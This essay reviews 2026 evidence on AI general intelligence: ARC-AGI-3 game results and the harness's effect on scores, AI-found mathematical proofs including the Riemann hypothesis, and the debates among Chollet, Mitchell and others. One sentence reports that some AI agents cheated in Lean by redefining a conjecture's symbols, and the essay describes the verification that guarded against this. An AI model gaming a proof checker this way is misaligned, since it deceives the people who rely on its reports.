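| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small does nearly as well as the leading models on the first version's puzzles but can hardly play the games, so a high score on those puzzles is poor evidence that a model can explore and learn for itself. The leading models have now done so, at least in this kind of game.

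GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of game levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person. The model kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. When researchers also let it run code, it wrote a separate program for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

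This is close to what we would expect if the model were generally intelligent, but there are reasons for doubt. The score counts only actions during the test, whereas Chollet's definition also counts what the system learned beforehand. If OpenAI trained the model on thousands of similar games, its efficiency would be less impressive, and outsiders can't check whether it did. The model also used a lot of computation between moves. Its best run on the 55 games used to test commercial models cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human players received about $13 per attempt plus $5 for a success. ARC Prize itself doesn't call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

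### Memory and other supporting software

A language model plays a game through software called a harness, which passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. The choice of harness can change the score as much as the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes down, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own system for preserving earlier reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 35.2 per cent with the standard harness and 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's system.

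OpenAI had studied the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. These settings contain no information about the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to everyone.

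A harness can also contain help that people designed for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one for Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on a different game. Much of the credit for the higher score should go to the people who had worked out a suitable strategy.

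A more elaborate system, described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), cleared 143 of 183 public levels and typically used about a quarter fewer actions than the baseline on those it cleared. ARC Prize noticed the same pattern in GPT-6 Astra, which played efficiently once it had worked out the rules. The paper attributes the difficulty of working out the rules to perception, the step from a grid of numbers to objects in space, but ARC Prize had argued at the launch that perception was not the limiting factor.

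### Commercial games

General models have also finished games made for people. GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only screenshots, and it beat the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer. Peter Whidden's agent, by contrast, had to train on Pokémon Red before it could explore the map.

Pokémon is a familiar game, though. Players have written many guides to it, and a language model has probably been trained on a lot of them. The same GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where no guide could help and the official harness kept erasing the model's reasoning. The pictures-only harness makes the Pokémon result more informative, since software that reads the game's memory and draws a map would do part of the player's work. But nobody seems to have changed the harness one part at a time to measure how much the success in Pokémon depends on it,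 as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3.

Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI, showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. This was a better test of how the model handles an unfamiliar game, because the challenge was randomised and the game came out after the model's training data ended. Knowledge of the first game would still have helped, as it would help a human player.

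### Easy questions, asked more than once

A model that can learn a new game may still fail at simple tasks, and a single test score gives little information about how such errors are distributed. Suppose two models each answer 98 per cent of a set of easy questions correctly. The first always gets the same 2 per cent wrong and the rest right, so it scores 98 per cent each time the test is repeated. The second has a 2 per cent chance of getting any question wrong on each attempt, so it answers a given question correctly ten times in a row only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰).

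Users could find the first model's weak spots in advance and avoid them. The second model could slip on any question, although asking it each question several times and taking the most common answer would catch most of the slips. People slip too, so a fair comparison would also ask them the same questions repeatedly.

### Research mathematics in 2026

An open problem is a strictly unfamiliar task, because no solution exists for a model to have memorised. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of results from AI systems and mathematicians who relied heavily on them. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for one year was four.

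Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. One might expect the AI share to be higher, because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample just by searching. The other AI results included general proofs, which have to cover every case.

A series of mathematical results began in May, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released 372 results at once. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a single agent produced almost every one of them from a single prompt.

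These successes came from a much larger number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and that 63 per cent of the 372 results were full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems tried. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it had not disclosed how often the model failed. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an October result cost $100 to $1,000 on average.

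The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that this took months of repeated work guided by an expert, unlike most of OpenAI's October results. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

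The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, the language in which Google DeepMind's agents had cheated by redefining the symbols in a conjecture. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers checked for this kind of trick by writing out the hypothesis in a separate file, using only definitions that experts had already vetted. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement, and several other programs then checked the proof itself.

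Few people had predicted this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved before the end of the year.

### What the proofs count against, and what they leave open

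A system that only matched patterns narrowly would do well on problems close to those in its training text and fail elsewhere. The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, a mathematician whose favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that had developed it, in solving two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". The trick was in the published literature, but the model could not have learned there to use it on those problems. Mathematicians do much of their own work by applying known methods to unexpected problems.

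Mathematics is nevertheless a favourable subject for these systems. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models do well wherever they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check their answers. Mathematics offers both. A model can try an argument, find that a step fails, and try another, as many times as its developer will pay for. There is no such check on whether a company's strategy is wise or a eulogy is moving. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding, and the results in mathematics don't rule that out.

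They also reveal little about how the systems found the proofs. OpenAI used an unreleased model and published the prompts and a summary of the attempts for only ten of the 372 results. Claude's written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It will take a long time to establish whether this proof contains either.

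The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, which a proof nobody understands doesn't do. Even if they are right, their objection concerns the value of the proof, not the ability of the system that found it. Some of the year's results do meet their standard. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) concerns a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof human experts have already unpacked. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects more of this, and writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he has no doubt mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do new things.

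### The claim that general intelligence is already here

Before any of these proofs, four researchers at the University of California, San Diego had argued that the question was settled, in a comment published in *Nature* in February, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They assume that people have general intelligence, although people vary in ability and nobody has to be an expert in everything to qualify. By the same standard, they argue, the best language models also qualify, because they perform well across many kinds of task. Mikhail Belkin had earlier helped draw attention to double descent.

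Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that such models only find patterns in data: "All intelligence, human or artificial, must extract structure from correlational data." This seems too strong, because people also learn by acting and seeing what happens. But a model that plays ARC-AGI-3 learns that way too, so the point no longer separates people from machines. Chen and colleagues also object to sceptics who respond to each success by predicting that machines will fail at something slightly harder.

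A month after the comment appeared, ARC-AGI-3 seemed to refute it, since the best model scored 0.5 per cent on games that members of the public could solve. By September, that counterexample no longer held. The evidence for the comment's conclusion is therefore much stronger now than in February, when its authors were probably too confident.

Another objection is that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". *Turing cycles* (2026) makes this complaint, and finds the question itself more troublesome than the answer. The second term often implies more, such as that a system could do most jobs or match people at everything they can learn. ARC Prize, for example, uses it to mean the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model could be generally intelligent by the comment's standard and still fall well short of ARC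 Prize's.

### Skill mistaken for intelligence

Chollet objects that great skill can come from extensive preparation. A student who has seen every question in advance may get full marks without being able to learn anything new. For years, results on the ARC puzzles supported this view of language models, which kept getting better at examinations but made little progress on tasks nobody had prepared them for. The leading models now solve these puzzles too, and learn the games in fewer actions than people, so the objection has lost its best evidence.

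The possibility of hidden preparation remains, as does the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that a model's reasoning, unlike a person's, depends on how much it knows about the subject. That contrast is exaggerated, since people also reason better about what they know. ARC Prize also describes the gap it measures as a moving target and plans to replace each test that models master. This is reasonable for measurement, but anyone who claims that machines lack intelligence should say in advance what result would prove the claim wrong. ARC Prize did make one such prediction, about the number of actions, and openly reported that the prediction had failed.

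Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long warned against taking test scores at face value, puts more weight on the unevenness of models' abilities. The title of Mitchell's Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, refers to the way models excel at some tasks and fail at others that seem no harder. Human abilities tend to go together, and exams designed for people rely on this. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the objects in a picture, so nobody needs to test their counting. A model may need a separate test for each ability. For example, the transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately gave the wrong forces.

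Defenders of the models can reply that human minds are uneven too. People forget telephone numbers within seconds and misjudge simple probabilities, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Unevenness is a good reason to distrust predictions from one task to another, but it doesn't show that a system has no broad ability. The leading models also seem to be getting less uneven, at least on the tests people have thought of.

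### Evolution as a blind optimiser

The example of evolution suggests that "mere optimisation" is not the opposite of intelligence, though both of these positions can treat it that way. Natural selection has no foresight and favours only whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced human brains, and neuroscientists can't read most of what those brains compute. So the fact that training is a blind search for a high score, or that nobody understands the result, is no evidence against intelligence. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success at collecting reward in many environments, so on their definition optimisation and intelligence could hardly be opposites.

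A blind optimiser produces broad ability only when broad ability is rewarded. Evolution produced spiders, which build excellent webs and do little else. An agent that trains on Breakout gains nothing from other abilities, and the hide-and-seek agents that built forts had no advantage when they had to build a shelter. Training a model to predict text about every subject, and then to solve many kinds of checkable problems, favours widely applicable methods much more strongly.

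The comparison with evolution is weakened by the fact that a genome stores far less than a large model's parameters. The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each would fit into 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify the strengths of the trillions of connections in a brain. Evolution therefore had to equip people to learn most of what they know, such as French or the rules of chess, from the limited experience of one lifetime. A large model's parameters take up hundreds or thousands of times as much space, and training writes knowledge into them directly. Such a model can succeed at many tasks because it has stored many separate skills, so a long list of successes is weaker evidence of an ability to learn than it would be for a person. This is a reason to give extra weight to tests such as ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to learn the rules during the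 test.
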